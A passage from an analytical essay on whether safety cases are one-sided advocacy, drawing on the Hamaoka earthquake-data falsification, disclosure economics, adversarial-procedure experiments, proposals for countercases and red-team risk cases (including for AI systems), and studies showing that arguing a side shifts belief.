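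Leveson's 2011 paper suggested that pressure from regulated companies had often driven American interest in performance-based regulation. Peter Wilkinson objected that the North Sea regime came from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster. Cullen had concluded that prescriptive rules alone were not enough and recommended combining rules with goals. Wilkinson wrote that complying was "not a cheap and easy exercise". He also cited a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, in which some companies doubted that their safety cases were worth the cost. In one or two instances, the expense threatened to make continued operation uneconomic.

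Wilkinson helped to develop that regime at the Health and Safety Executive, so he has a personal interest in defending it. But his account of its origin is sound and shows that industry did not invent offshore safety cases for its own convenience. It doesn't refute what Leveson heard, because an American company can ask for safety cases in the hope of avoiding something stricter even if a British inquiry first imposed them on a reluctant industry. A regime's origin also doesn't change the incentives of a company that has to submit a case under it. The pump company would have the same reason to hide its late alarms even if it had campaigned against safety cases.

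### Earthquake data at the Hamaoka nuclear plant

Apart from BAE Systems' disputed conduct in the Nimrod case, few deliberate omissions from safety cases are on the public record. The best-documented recent example is a Japanese licensing submission. It was not called a safety case, but it had the same purpose of persuading a regulator, with evidence, that a nuclear plant was safe enough to run.

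Chubu Electric, a large Japanese utility, shut down its Hamaoka plant in 2011 at the government's request, because a huge earthquake is likely in the area. To restart two of the reactors, the company had to estimate the strongest shaking they might have to withstand. In 2019 it explained its method to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). For each earthquake scenario, it simulated the shaking 20 times with different random numbers, then used the simulation closest to the average as the representative one.

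Chubu Electric later admitted in its *浜岡原子力発電所の新規制基準適合性審査における基準地震動策定に係る不適切事案に関する報告書* (2026) that its staff had instead produced many sets of 20 simulations for a single scenario, perhaps 100 sets, and then chosen one. They did this from 2012 at the latest, in at least 105 of 225 cases. Someone who can keep drawing new sets will eventually get a mild result by luck. As an invented example, if each set had a 5% chance of producing a representative simulation as mild as the company wanted, 100 independent sets would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one.

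In 2018 the staff began to use a second method. They picked the simulation they wanted from perhaps 2,000, then chose 19 others so that their pick would be closest to the average. For some scenarios, they consulted the engineers responsible for the plant's buildings and equipment before choosing it. Staff told investigators they had used this method in 80 cases, though by March 2026 the company had confirmed only three from documents. In September, a committee of outside lawyers found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

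The company began using the second method after the regulator, the NRA, told it in May 2018 to consider earthquakes on a fault close to the plant and to assume that they could begin less than 8 kilometres down. The company changed the depth to 5 kilometres and had to redo its calculations. Staff found no suitable result for this fault with the first method, so they tried the second. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, guesses that they wanted to keep the horizontal shaking from going far above the company's existing design figure of 1,200 gal, or about 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity. Kamisawa writes for a group critical of nuclear power, but the company's own account supports the guess. Its staff searched the pool for simulations that stayed within the existing design limits.

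The committee also found that top managers had pressed the people who did the calculations to help win approval. Managers had made an early restart a key business target and harshly reprimanded the team for delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026). This pressure gave the engineers a reason to care about approval even without a share of the profits.

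All this is hard to explain as an innocent mistake. An engineer might sincerely see the first method as a way to avoid freak results, but nobody can choose 19 simulations to make a favourite look average and also believe that it was selected for being closest to the average. From August 2018, colleagues in the same department repeatedly objected that the documents for the NRA did not describe what the staff were doing, but the company did not change them. The NRA's staff later found that the company had also overwritten data after they began to investigate, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026).

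We can't conclude from this that the plant was unsafe. The company said in March 2026 that it had not yet established what result the proper method would have given. Some staff may have been confident that the plant would survive any likely earthquake, but their selection would still have been deliberate.

### Why the penalties did not deter Chubu Electric

In hindsight, the concealment did the company far more harm than good. The company withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. It also expects to record a special loss of 380 billion yen (*Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, Japanese media reported that officials had placed the violation in the most serious of four categories (张, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*, 2026).

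A heavy penalty does not deter people who expect not to be caught, and the staff at Hamaoka were not caught for about thirteen years. A 5% risk of discovery each year would add up to about 49% over that time, but they may have looked no further ahead than the next meeting with the regulator. The penalty also fell partly on the wrong people. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation, whereas the team that did the calculations had faced reprimands for every delay.

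Liability for accidents has a similar weakness. A severe earthquake may not strike for decades, and by then the people who chose the simulations will have retired. Liability should work better for the pump company, because a faulty alarm could injure patients within months and hospitals would report it.

Professional duty had more effect at Hamaoka, though it worked slowly. Besides the colleagues who objected, whistleblowers reported the falsification in 2019 and 2021, but senior managers dismissed them, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). A whistleblower's tip eventually led to the investigation that exposed the falsification. Conscientious employees made detection more likely, although they did not stop the concealment, and in the model a higher chance of detection can be enough to change a company's choice.

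Reputation matters most to a company that expects to need the same regulator's trust again. Suppose the pump company plans four more products, and being caught would lower each one's chance of approval by 30 percentage points. At £9.5 million per approval, this adds £11.4 million to the penalty. The company would then report the late alarms once the chance of detection exceeded about 9%, rather than 14.25%.

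Expecting to deal with a regulator again gives a company a reason not to start hiding evidence. But if the company has already started, a long relationship can also make it harder to stop. By 2019 the NRA had already reviewed dozens of the Hamaoka cases, and if the company had described its real method then, it would have cast doubt on all of them.

### Signs that separate advocacy from bias

If authors just find what they look for, safety cases would have gaps even where nobody stands to gain from them. Advocates would leave out evidence mainly where it threatens approval and the flaw would be expensive to fix, and they would leave out more as the stakes rise. Events at Hamaoka in 2018 fit the prediction about advocates, because staff adopted a more blatant method when the regulator's demands became harder to meet.

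There is also some evidence that the misconduct may have been limited to the earthquake estimates, on which much of the plant's design depended. After the scandal broke, Chubu Electric compared about 44,000 pages of documents on one reactor with the evidence behind them. It also searched about 78,000 pages of that evidence for signs that its staff had ordered improper analyses. Apart from the earthquake estimates, which it had not finished checking, it found no similar cases. This is weak support, because the company was checking its own work and comparing documents cannot reveal a test that nobody ran.

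Omitting more bad results when more depends on approval does not prove deliberate selection, because motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern. An engineer who badly wants a restart may sincerely find more reasons to dismiss bad results as the stakes rise. Private records that differ from the submission are better evidence. An engineer with confirmation bias would have no hidden result to record, and one engaged in motivated reasoning might record a bad result and explain it away but would not need to lie to the regulator about how the work was done. At Hamaoka, the contractor reported to the company that staff had swapped simulations, while the submission described the honest method. When the NRA asked for the contractor's reports in October 2025, the department concerned told the company's compliance office that it could not give the regulator a reasonable explanation.

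In 2005, contractors preparing a licence application for Yucca Mountain, a proposed nuclear waste store in Nevada, discovered emails by government scientists who had studied how water would seep into the site. Physics Today's *Yucca Mountain e-mails indicate data were falsified* reports that one scientist had kept "2 sets of files", one to satisfy the quality assurance staff and one that the scientist actually used. Another email, which the Las Vegas Sun printed, listed the maps of water infiltration among the things the project needed to work "no matter what".

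The emails mainly suggested that scientists had falsified paperwork about how they did the research, so they are weaker evidence of advocacy than they seem. The Energy Department's early investigations found the research itself sound, according to the Las Vegas Sun, and a department official testified that there was no evidence that the underlying science was affected. The department was not impartial, because it wanted to build the store. Still, the two sets of files show only that someone deceived the quality assurance staff, not that anyone hid evidence of danger.

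We can't estimate how common strategic advocacy is from cases like these, because we learn about them only when somebody keeps a record or talks. Regulators could learn more by taking a random sample of safety cases and comparing each one with the company's raw test data, internal emails and contractors' reports. If advocacy is common, they should find that authors with the most to gain from approval left out more of the counter-evidence they knew about.

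## The case for letting authors argue one side

Regulators would not need to know how common strategic advocacy is if they could reach the right decisions even when every author was an advocate. Criminal courts work on roughly this principle. Nobody faults a defence lawyer for leaving out the evidence of guilt, because a prosecutor will present it.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group compares safety cases to legal cases. In court, the prosecution and the defence each prepare their own case and face cross-examination before the judge and jury decide. The group suggests that if engineers adopted this model, it would be proper for a safety case to argue only that the system is safe. By that standard, today's practice lacks a separate case that the system is unsafe.

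The full defence of one-sided safety cases combines four claims. Authors know their systems best, so they should make the argument. An author who openly argues one side misleads readers less than one they mistake for neutral. Someone else tests the case. The decision-maker then weighs both sides.

### What the author knows and what the reader assumes

An engineer who has spent three years on the invented pump knows which prototypes over-delivered and which tubing caused trouble. A regulator writing the safety case would have to get most of this from the company. Wilkinson points out that even oil platforms that look alike usually have unique designs and equipment. He thinks detailed rules can work for American nuclear submarines because the boats are so similar. The British and Australian offshore regimes leave the arguments to the company and have a regulator scrutinise them.

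The same knowledge makes the author good at leaving things out. Defenders of advocacy can accept this and reply that readers will allow for it once they know the safety case argues one side. A reviewer who takes the pump engineers for neutral analysts will assume that they would have mentioned a bad series of alarm tests, while one who knows they are advocates will ask whether they left out a series.

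The defense of one-sided argument doesn't fit safety cases well. A definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling" calls for advocacy, but the result reads like an engineering report, so a reviewer may not treat it as advocacy. Authors may not see it as advocacy either, especially if arguing that a system is safe has convinced them that it is.

Wilkinson puts most weight on the reviewer. He says the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by a regulator because of confirmation bias. He complains that Leveson's paper pays too little attention to the need for an effective regulator. He adds that British and Australian regulators seemed to have higher quality, status and pay than their American counterparts, "at least in the past".

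This explains what the challenge is for, but Wilkinson offers no evidence of how often it succeeds. He was also the main designer of Australia's offshore safety authority. If he is right, though, a regulator who asks hard questions could catch deliberate omissions as well as honest bias. Economists have worked out when such questions would be enough.

### How a suspicious reader can force disclosure

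Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist who sells boxes of 0 to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number or be vague about it, but may not lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the seller says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

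The same argument applies to the pump's air alarm. Suppose the reviewer knows that the company ran sixty tests with nutrient solution, but doesn't know how many alarms came late. Any number from zero to four is equally likely, and the more late alarms the reviewer expects, the lower the company's chance of approval.

1. At first, the reviewer treats silence as average and assumes two late alarms. Companies with none or one then do better to report their results.
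2. The reviewer realises that silent companies have two, three or four late alarms, an average of three. Companies with two now report.
3. Only companies with three or four are still silent, and their average is 3.5. Companies with three now report.
4. Silence now means four late alarms, so a company with four gains nothing by it.

Economists call this process unravelling. The invented company, which had three late alarms, would have to disclose them.

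Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. He calls the situation a persuasion game, and one of his examples of an interested party is a regulated firm trying to influence a regulator. Let θ be the quality of a product, *x* the seller's data and *r*(*x*) the seller's report. A seller can always report everything, and so will never choose a report that makes the buyer think worse of the product than the full data would. In symbols, for every possible *x*,

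E[θ | *r*(*x*)] ≥ E[θ | *x*]

The left side is the quality the buyer expects after reading the report, and the right side is the quality the buyer would expect after seeing all the data. Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal the quality the buyer expected at the start. If the left side were ever larger, its average would be larger too, which is impossible. The two sides are therefore always equal, so no selective report can leave the buyer with a better opinion than the full data would.

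This result depends on strong assumptions: the seller cannot lie, buyers can check any statement at no cost, and they know both that the seller has the information and which way the seller wants to sway them. Grossman restricts the argument to facts that an outsider could verify, such as the weight of a diamond, so it does not cover a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". The claim that a pump is acceptably safe is more like the doctor's claim than the diamond's weight, although an outsider could check many of the test results behind it.

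Milgrom points out another demanding assumption, that buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only *k* of the seller's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller shows the *k* most favourable pieces. The buyer correctly assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown, but never learns how much worse they are. A reviewer with time to read only three of the company's twenty test reports is in the same position.

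Real people also tend to be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran a laboratory game in which a sender saw a secret number and either disclosed it truthfully or stayed silent, and a receiver then guessed it. Senders benefited from high guesses, so they disclosed high numbers and hid low ones. Hiding low numbers worked because many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A regulator gets such feedback slowly, since a flaw in an approved system may take years to cause an accident.

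### Two partisans or one neutral

If readers are too trusting or know too little, a rival advocate might make up for it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, as is commonly believed. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker reasons well about the parties' motives and knows what information matters. If the decision-maker does neither, competition is generally not enough. Competition helps when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision-maker then needs less knowledge and less skill in reasoning about motives.

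According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, full disclosure in this model requires at least one party to want the truth known, whatever it is. The pump company would want to publish a perfect alarm record, and a group representing injured patients would want to publish the three late alarms. A rival manufacturer might not want to publish the late alarms, because if both companies had bought the same slow sensor, neither would want to mention it.

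These results are about parties that already have verifiable information. Competition can reveal the late alarms only if the patients' group can get the test records, and the results don't explain why anyone would run the tests.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask in *Advocates* why an organisation would use two partisans when it could hire one neutral investigator. In their model, nobody can observe how hard an investigator looks for evidence, so pay can depend only on the final decision.

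In a simplified version, a regulator is reviewing a pump already in use and can extend its licence to new patients, restrict the licence, or leave it unchanged. There may be evidence for extending the licence and, separately, evidence for restricting it. Searching for either kind costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If both kinds are found, they cancel out and the licence stays unchanged.

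A neutral investigator earns a bonus, *w*, if the licence changes in either direction. An investigator who searches on one side can expect *xw* − *K*. One who searches on both sides can expect 2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − 2*K*, because the licence changes only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search is worth the trouble only if

*w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − 2*x*)]

With two advocates, each one earns a bonus only if the licence changes in the direction they argue for. When both search, this happens to each of them with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so the bonus need only satisfy

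*w* ≥ *K* / [*x*(1 − *x*)]

Suppose each search costs £10,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. The neutral investigator needs a bonus of about £83,300 and earns £35,000 on average for two searches that cost £20,000. Each advocate needs a bonus of about £47,600 and earns £10,000 on average, so the pair costs the regulator only £20,000. If searches succeed half the time or more, no bonus will persuade the neutral investigator to search on both sides.

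A neutral investigator costs more to employ because finding strong evidence on both sides leads to the same decision as finding nothing. When pay depends on the decision, someone who did twice the work earns the same as someone who did none. An advocate doesn't have this problem, because someone else is responsible for making the other side's case.

The advantage would shrink if a regulator could pay for effort or for useful findings. But *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper, finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones even when pay can depend on the information an agent provides as well as on the decision.

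Regulators already have half of this arrangement, because the pump company gains from approval and so has a reason to find evidence of safety. But in the model, the benefits depend on a second party who gains from finding evidence against approval, since an advocate who gains only from approval has no reason to look for it.

### Adversarial procedure in the laboratory

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began experiments comparing adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties present the evidence, with inquisitorial procedure, in which a neutral official does. In *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking* (1972), Thibaut, Walker and Lind asked participants to judge a man who had injured another in a bar fight and pleaded self-defence. Some participants had first read about similar cases in which the conduct was unlawful, which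 led them to expect guilt. They then heard the facts from one neutral presenter or from two opposing ones. The expectation affected their judgement less when two opponents presented the facts.

This supports the case for advocacy, because Leveson fears that reviewers share the author's bias. A reviewer who has approved ten good pumps may expect the eleventh to be good, and an opponent could weaken that expectation. But participants received the same facts under both procedures, so the experiment could not show whether opponents would discover or reveal more.

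The next year, the group studied discovery in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973). Law students played lawyers who could obtain facts at a cost. When the first facts went against a client, lawyers representing that client searched harder than neutral lawyers. As a result, the evidence that reached the decision-maker looked more evenly balanced than the facts were.

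By the same logic, an opponent in a safety review would search hardest for problems when the pump looked safe. That is useful if the danger is rare and well hidden. But it may also make a safe pump look less safe than it is, and patients may wait longer for it.

The most direct evidence on concealment comes from a later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000), which compared how well the two procedures revealed hidden facts. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more when only one party knew a damaging fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the other party had some clue to it.

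Only the company knows about the late alarms. An outside opponent would not know to ask about the nutrient tests without some hint, such as complaints from hospitals about slow alarms. None of these experiments involved engineers or safety cases, and a short laboratory dispute is much simpler than a review that lasts years. Still, the experiments give little support to the idea that opposition alone will reveal what an author hides.

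### Ways to supply an opponent

Several authors have proposed ways to add the opposing arguments that safety cases lack. One is what the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group calls an "unsafe case", a separate argument that the system is dangerous. The group accepts either two documents or one that puts proportionate effort into both sides. It insists that the negative case exist in some form and that the duty holder consider it alongside the positive one.

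The group also suggests that reviewers write formal counter-arguments, because authors who work alone find it hard to criticise their own thinking. In its example, an author claims to have identified all threats to a system. A challenger names a threat missing from the register, and the author replies that the threat is unrealistic where the system operates. A challenger to the pump case could similarly name allergic reactions to the tubing, and the company would have to answer on the record.

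The duty holder in the proposal is the person or organisation accountable for meeting a legal duty, which may well be the company that runs the system. In that case, the comparison with a court fails because the company would be both defendant and judge.

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's (2020) method for building more rigorous assurance cases, includes a countercase, which is a structured argument that the top-level claim is false. They suggest assigning the countercase to a different team, whose viewpoint might produce unexpected objections.

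They also warn that a completely independent team might build an argument so different from the original that many of its objections would be irrelevant. One solution is for the opponent to start from the original case, attack each of its claims, and try to support each doubt that the author says they have dealt with. For the pump, the opponent would respond to the claim that the hazard log is complete by looking for a missing hazard. This keeps the objections relevant, but it may also confine the opponent to questions that the author thought of first.

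The opponent has an easier task than the author in one respect. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a single strong objection can establish the countercase, just as an attacker needs to find only one weakness in a computer system. The three late alarms are enough to refute Goal 3, that the alarm sounds before air can reach the patient. They don't by themselves prove that the pump is unacceptably dangerous, since nurses might notice the air in time. But a regulator should not presume that a pump is safe, the way a court presumes that the accused is innocent, so the opponent only has to show that the company hasn't made its case.

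Authors can also argue against themselves on a smaller scale. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to compare each claim with its counterclaim, which is its negation, and to ask how well the evidence tells the two apart. They recommend a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim, which combines the same two probabilities as the likelihood ratio:

[*P*(*e* | *c*) − *P*(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [*P*(*e* | *c*) + *P*(*e* | ¬*c*)]

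Here, *e* is the evidence, *c* is the claim and ¬*c* is the counterclaim. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that scores near zero is nearly worthless. With the probabilities from the earlier flow-test example, a pass on the three middle-range tests scores about 0.02, and a pass at 1 millilitre an hour scores about 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are usually enough. Assessing evidence this way could help an honest author notice a weak test, but an advocate can skip it or choose probabilities that favour the claim.

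They present countercases as a new idea whose usefulness they have yet to evaluate. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) still includes them in its description of Assurance 2.0, so the idea has lasted. Assurance 2.0 as a whole does not seem to be widely known. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way to gain confidence in a case.

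The proposal closest to a real trial concerns artificial intelligence. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) respond to Leveson's complaint that safety arguments often omit important threats and that reviewers may not notice. They recommend that regulators and companies review "risk cases" alongside developers' safety cases, which they describe as putting AI systems "on trial". A third-party red team, a group of experts who look for ways a system could cause harm, would write the risk case, and the reviewers would decide on the basis of both documents.

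The term "risk case" comes from Haddon-Cave, who wanted risk cases to replace safety cases, but Clymer and colleagues want both. They propose that the two sides answer each other several times and meet in person, as at the FDA's advisory committees, where outside experts discuss a product largely in public and vote. They also suggest that regulators fund competent red teams, so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case. A funded red team would meet Dewatripont and Tirole's requirement for a second party better than the developer's own staff would by writing a countercase, provided that the team gains something from finding a real danger.

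Developers and governments have shown more interest in the paper's other half, which sets out arguments that an AI system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have built directly on those arguments. It gives two examples, both of which help the author's side: a template for arguing that a system lacks dangerous hacking abilities, and a sketch of a case that a developer can keep a system under control.

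### Where the comparison with a court breaks down

Usually nobody has the job of arguing against a safety case, so the reviewer of the pump company's case has to act as both opponent and judge. Defenders of advocacy can reasonably reply that an expert regulator could fill both roles. Milgrom and Roberts found that a well-informed and suspicious decision-maker may not need competing parties, and judges in inquisitorial systems question witnesses themselves. But this defence of advocacy depends on how much the regulator knows, rather than on a contest between two sides.

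A more serious problem follows, because readers can learn from an author's silence only if they know what the author could have said. In the unravelling example, the reviewer knew that the company had run the nutrient tests. If the reviewer instead thinks there is only a 20% chance that the company ran them, and would expect two late alarms from a company that didn't, then most silent companies have no test results to hide.

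The process then stops early. Companies with no more than two late alarms still report them, and those with three or four stay silent. The reviewer who sees no nutrient tests should expect

(0.8 × 2 + 0.08 × 3.5) / 0.88 ≈ 2.1 late alarms

The 0.8 is the share of companies that never ran the tests, and the 0.08 is the share that ran them and got three or four late alarms. Our company got three, so it does better to say nothing. The reviewer reasons correctly but cannot tell a company that hid bad results from one that never ran the tests.

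A regulator can partly repair this by announcing in advance what a safety case must contain. If every case must report alarm tests for every fluid on the label, a missing series stands out, and unravelling starts again. But this doesn't help with a hazard that nobody at the regulator has anticipated, such as the allergy to the tubing.

Trials also differ from safety reviews in where the evidence comes from. A crime usually leaves traces that both sides can look for, but much of the evidence in a safety case exists only because the author decided to produce it. Cross-examination cannot reveal how the pump performs at 1 millilitre an hour if nobody has measured it. This matters especially if the cause is cognitive bias, because an author with confirmation bias has no withheld results for an opponent to demand, so the opponent must be able to have new tests run.

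Finally, the theory assumes that advocates don't lie. In the Hamaoka case, Chubu Electric gave the regulator a false description of how staff chose the simulations, rather than just leaving the information out. A suspicious reader needs to be able to check for lies, and the author needs a reason to fear being caught.

### Five conditions for harmless advocacy

A one-sided safety case can be harmless if someone argues against it during the review and the reviewers are competent and independent, have access to the evidence, and can refuse approval. The theory and the experiments show why each of these conditions matters, but whether real regimes meet them is a separate factual question.

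Somebody must have the task of arguing against the case, whether a red team, a second group of engineers or the reviewer. They must also be no worse off for finding a problem than for finding none. An assessor who hopes the same company will hire them again does not meet this condition.

The opponent needs access to what the author left out as well as what the author submitted. For the pump, that means test logs, discarded runs and contractors' reports. The opponent also needs this access early. Bloomfield and Rushby consider good external reviewers a strong defence against confirmation bias, but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end of a project. An opponent who sees the test plan can ask for a run at 1 millilitre an hour while the laboratory is still set up for it. At the end of the project, the same request would cause a delay, and everybody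 would press the opponent to drop it.

A competent opponent needs time as well as skill. The opponent has to understand the pump well enough to guess where it might fail, and read enough of the evidence that the company can't show only its best results. Since the company's engineers know the pump better, the opponent may need a larger budget than seems fair for a critic.

An opponent's independence is partly financial and partly intellectual. An opponent whom the author pays has a reason to be gentle, and a team that trained with the pump's designers and starts from their hazard log may sincerely miss the same hazards. But a completely separate opponent may raise irrelevant objections, as Bloomfield and Rushby worry, so the best opponent probably knows the technology well but has no ties to the project.

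The power to refuse gives the company a reason to answer. Unravelling works only if the reviewer treats missing evidence as bad evidence and acts on it, which sometimes means refusing a sound pump because its maker didn't test it properly. That is hard when hospitals are waiting for the pump and nobody has shown that it is dangerous. But if the regulator refuses a pump only after somebody has proved it dangerous, the company has good reason to leave out the nutrient tests.

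## Whether arguing for a conclusion makes people believe it

A defence lawyer can argue for an acquittal while privately expecting a conviction. People who defend one-sided safety cases assume that engineers can also keep what they argue separate from what they believe, so that the pump company still knows what its pump can do after making the best case for it. If they can't, the cognitive and advocacy explanations may both be right. Engineers would argue for the pump because the company wants approval, and arguing for it would change what they believe.

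Psychologists and economists have randomly assigned people a side to argue, to test whether arguing changes what they believe. In many of these experiments, the researchers then pay participants for accurate answers, so that nobody gains by exaggerating.

### One case file read from two sides

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a real Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. The sample was 94. Participants worked in pairs, one on each side, and both read the same 27 pages of testimony. They guessed how much a real judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral outsider would find fair. Each pair then had half an hour to agree on a settlement and paid legal fees for any delay.

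The experimenters varied when people learned which side they were on. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and given both estimates. According to *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006), the hypothesis was that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

Pairs who knew their sides from the start disagreed more and settled less often than pairs who learned them later. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) compare this result with later ones in *Self-Persuasion*, an economics paper. They calculate that knowing the sides first widened the gap between the two people's guesses at the judge's award by 0.93 standard deviations, and the gap between their ideas of a fair settlement by 1.09. Everyone bargained under the same rules and for the same money,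 so hard bargaining alone can't explain why the timing mattered.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and found the same pattern, but with smaller gaps of 0.39 and 0.65 standard deviations. The drop in settlements was also much smaller, and their analysis favoured a model in which timing has no effect on settlement. They still call the replication a success. There is therefore better evidence that a role biases judgement than that the bias makes negotiations fail, and only the first claim matters for safety cases.

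In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997, *Creating Convergence*) gave 98 business students the same lawsuit and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining. This cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle from 35% to 4%. The students who made the list had the same sides and incentives as the others, so they seem to have been neglecting the weaknesses until asked about them, much like the programmers at QNX who mentioned missing results only when the question changed. In earlier work, the same researchers had told people about the bias, but this had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased and thought they were immune themselves.

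### Debaters and law students

At international debating competitions, organisers announce a topic, assign sides at random and give speakers fifteen minutes to prepare. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four such tournaments, just before they spoke and again after the debate. For example, for a motion that regretted free movement within the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's border-free area. They also estimated how likely their side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, a result that did not depend on their own skill. Accurate answers improved their chance of a cash prize.

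After fifteen minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion already rated factual statements that supported it as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the motion would win in other debates. The side they argued had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate.

Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly close these gaps, although debaters in the online tournaments could name 25% more opposing arguments afterwards than before. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 had no clear effect on the gaps either. The next day, the effect on factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates.

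These effects are modest, on average about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. The earlier effects may be larger because researchers picked divisive topics or because journals prefer striking results. A shift of 7 points would rarely make a sceptic believe the claim, but it took only fifteen minutes, and the debaters knew that their side had been assigned by chance.

Law students show a larger effect. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) had 391 of them act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. Each student played the government's lawyer, the defendant's lawyer or a judge. Afterwards, 50% of the government's lawyers predicted a government win, compared with 20% of the defendant's lawyers and 40% of the judges. Most had learned their role less than an hour earlier, and nobody had a client or a fee.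 Before some students answered, Spamann reminded them that they were no longer advocates and should give a neutral opinion. The reminder had no detectable effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Lawyers are supposed to learn to keep their advocacy from changing their beliefs. Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested whether they can in ten experiments with about 3,100 people, reported in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*. Giving people a reason to argue for someone changed their beliefs about that person's character and guilt, even when the experimenters paid for accuracy. The effect also appeared in practising lawyers.

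### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors, like safety engineers, judge technical evidence for a client who wants a particular answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five invented accounting problems with no clear solution. Half the auditors read that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The auditors' own valuations of the disputed items also favored the company more when they worked for it, but that difference could have been due to chance.

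An 8-point difference is small, but the auditors had reasons to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". However, the clients were imaginary and the auditors weren't paid for accuracy, so some may have answered as they thought the role required.

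Moore and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 112 members of the public. Buyers and sellers negotiated over an invented company, and each had an agent who advised them on its value. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see. The experimenters told the agents to be as impartial as they could, and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

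The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Agents on both sides suspected that their role had influenced them, but their estimates of the bias added up to only about $1 million, while the actual gap between their valuations was nearly $8 million.

The experimenters also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could earn future business if the client was pleased. The pay arrangement made no statistically significant difference to the agents' private valuations. In a third experiment, every agent received the flat fee, and the two sides' valuations still differed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed a little less biased than the rest, but this difference could also have been chance.

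### Role, payment and expectation

An engineer who writes a safety case has the job of arguing for it, works for a company that profits from approval, and starts from a stated claim. The experiments only partly separate these three influences.

The evidence is strongest that the job of arguing itself changes what people believe. Spamann's students and the agents on a flat fee came to favour their side even though they gained nothing if it turned out to be right. An engineer on a fixed salary with no stake in the launch could also come to favour the side they argue for.

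Payment may still affect what people believe, because the study had only about nine agents for each combination of side and pay, and the sums were too small to rule out an effect. Other experiments have found one. *Self-Persuasion* summarises an experiment by Chen and Gesche in which 99 people gave financial advice. Those who earned a commission for recommending a particular investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020), a post by two of the economists who studied the debaters, describes an experiment in which they told some participants that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well on an intelligence test. This made those participants more confident about their own scores, even when they were betting money on them.

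In these cases, payment gave people something to argue for. An engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe already has that, and nobody has shown whether a large reward would bias them much more than their salary does. This matters for the advocacy explanation because a company can change its bonuses more easily than it can stop needing approval.

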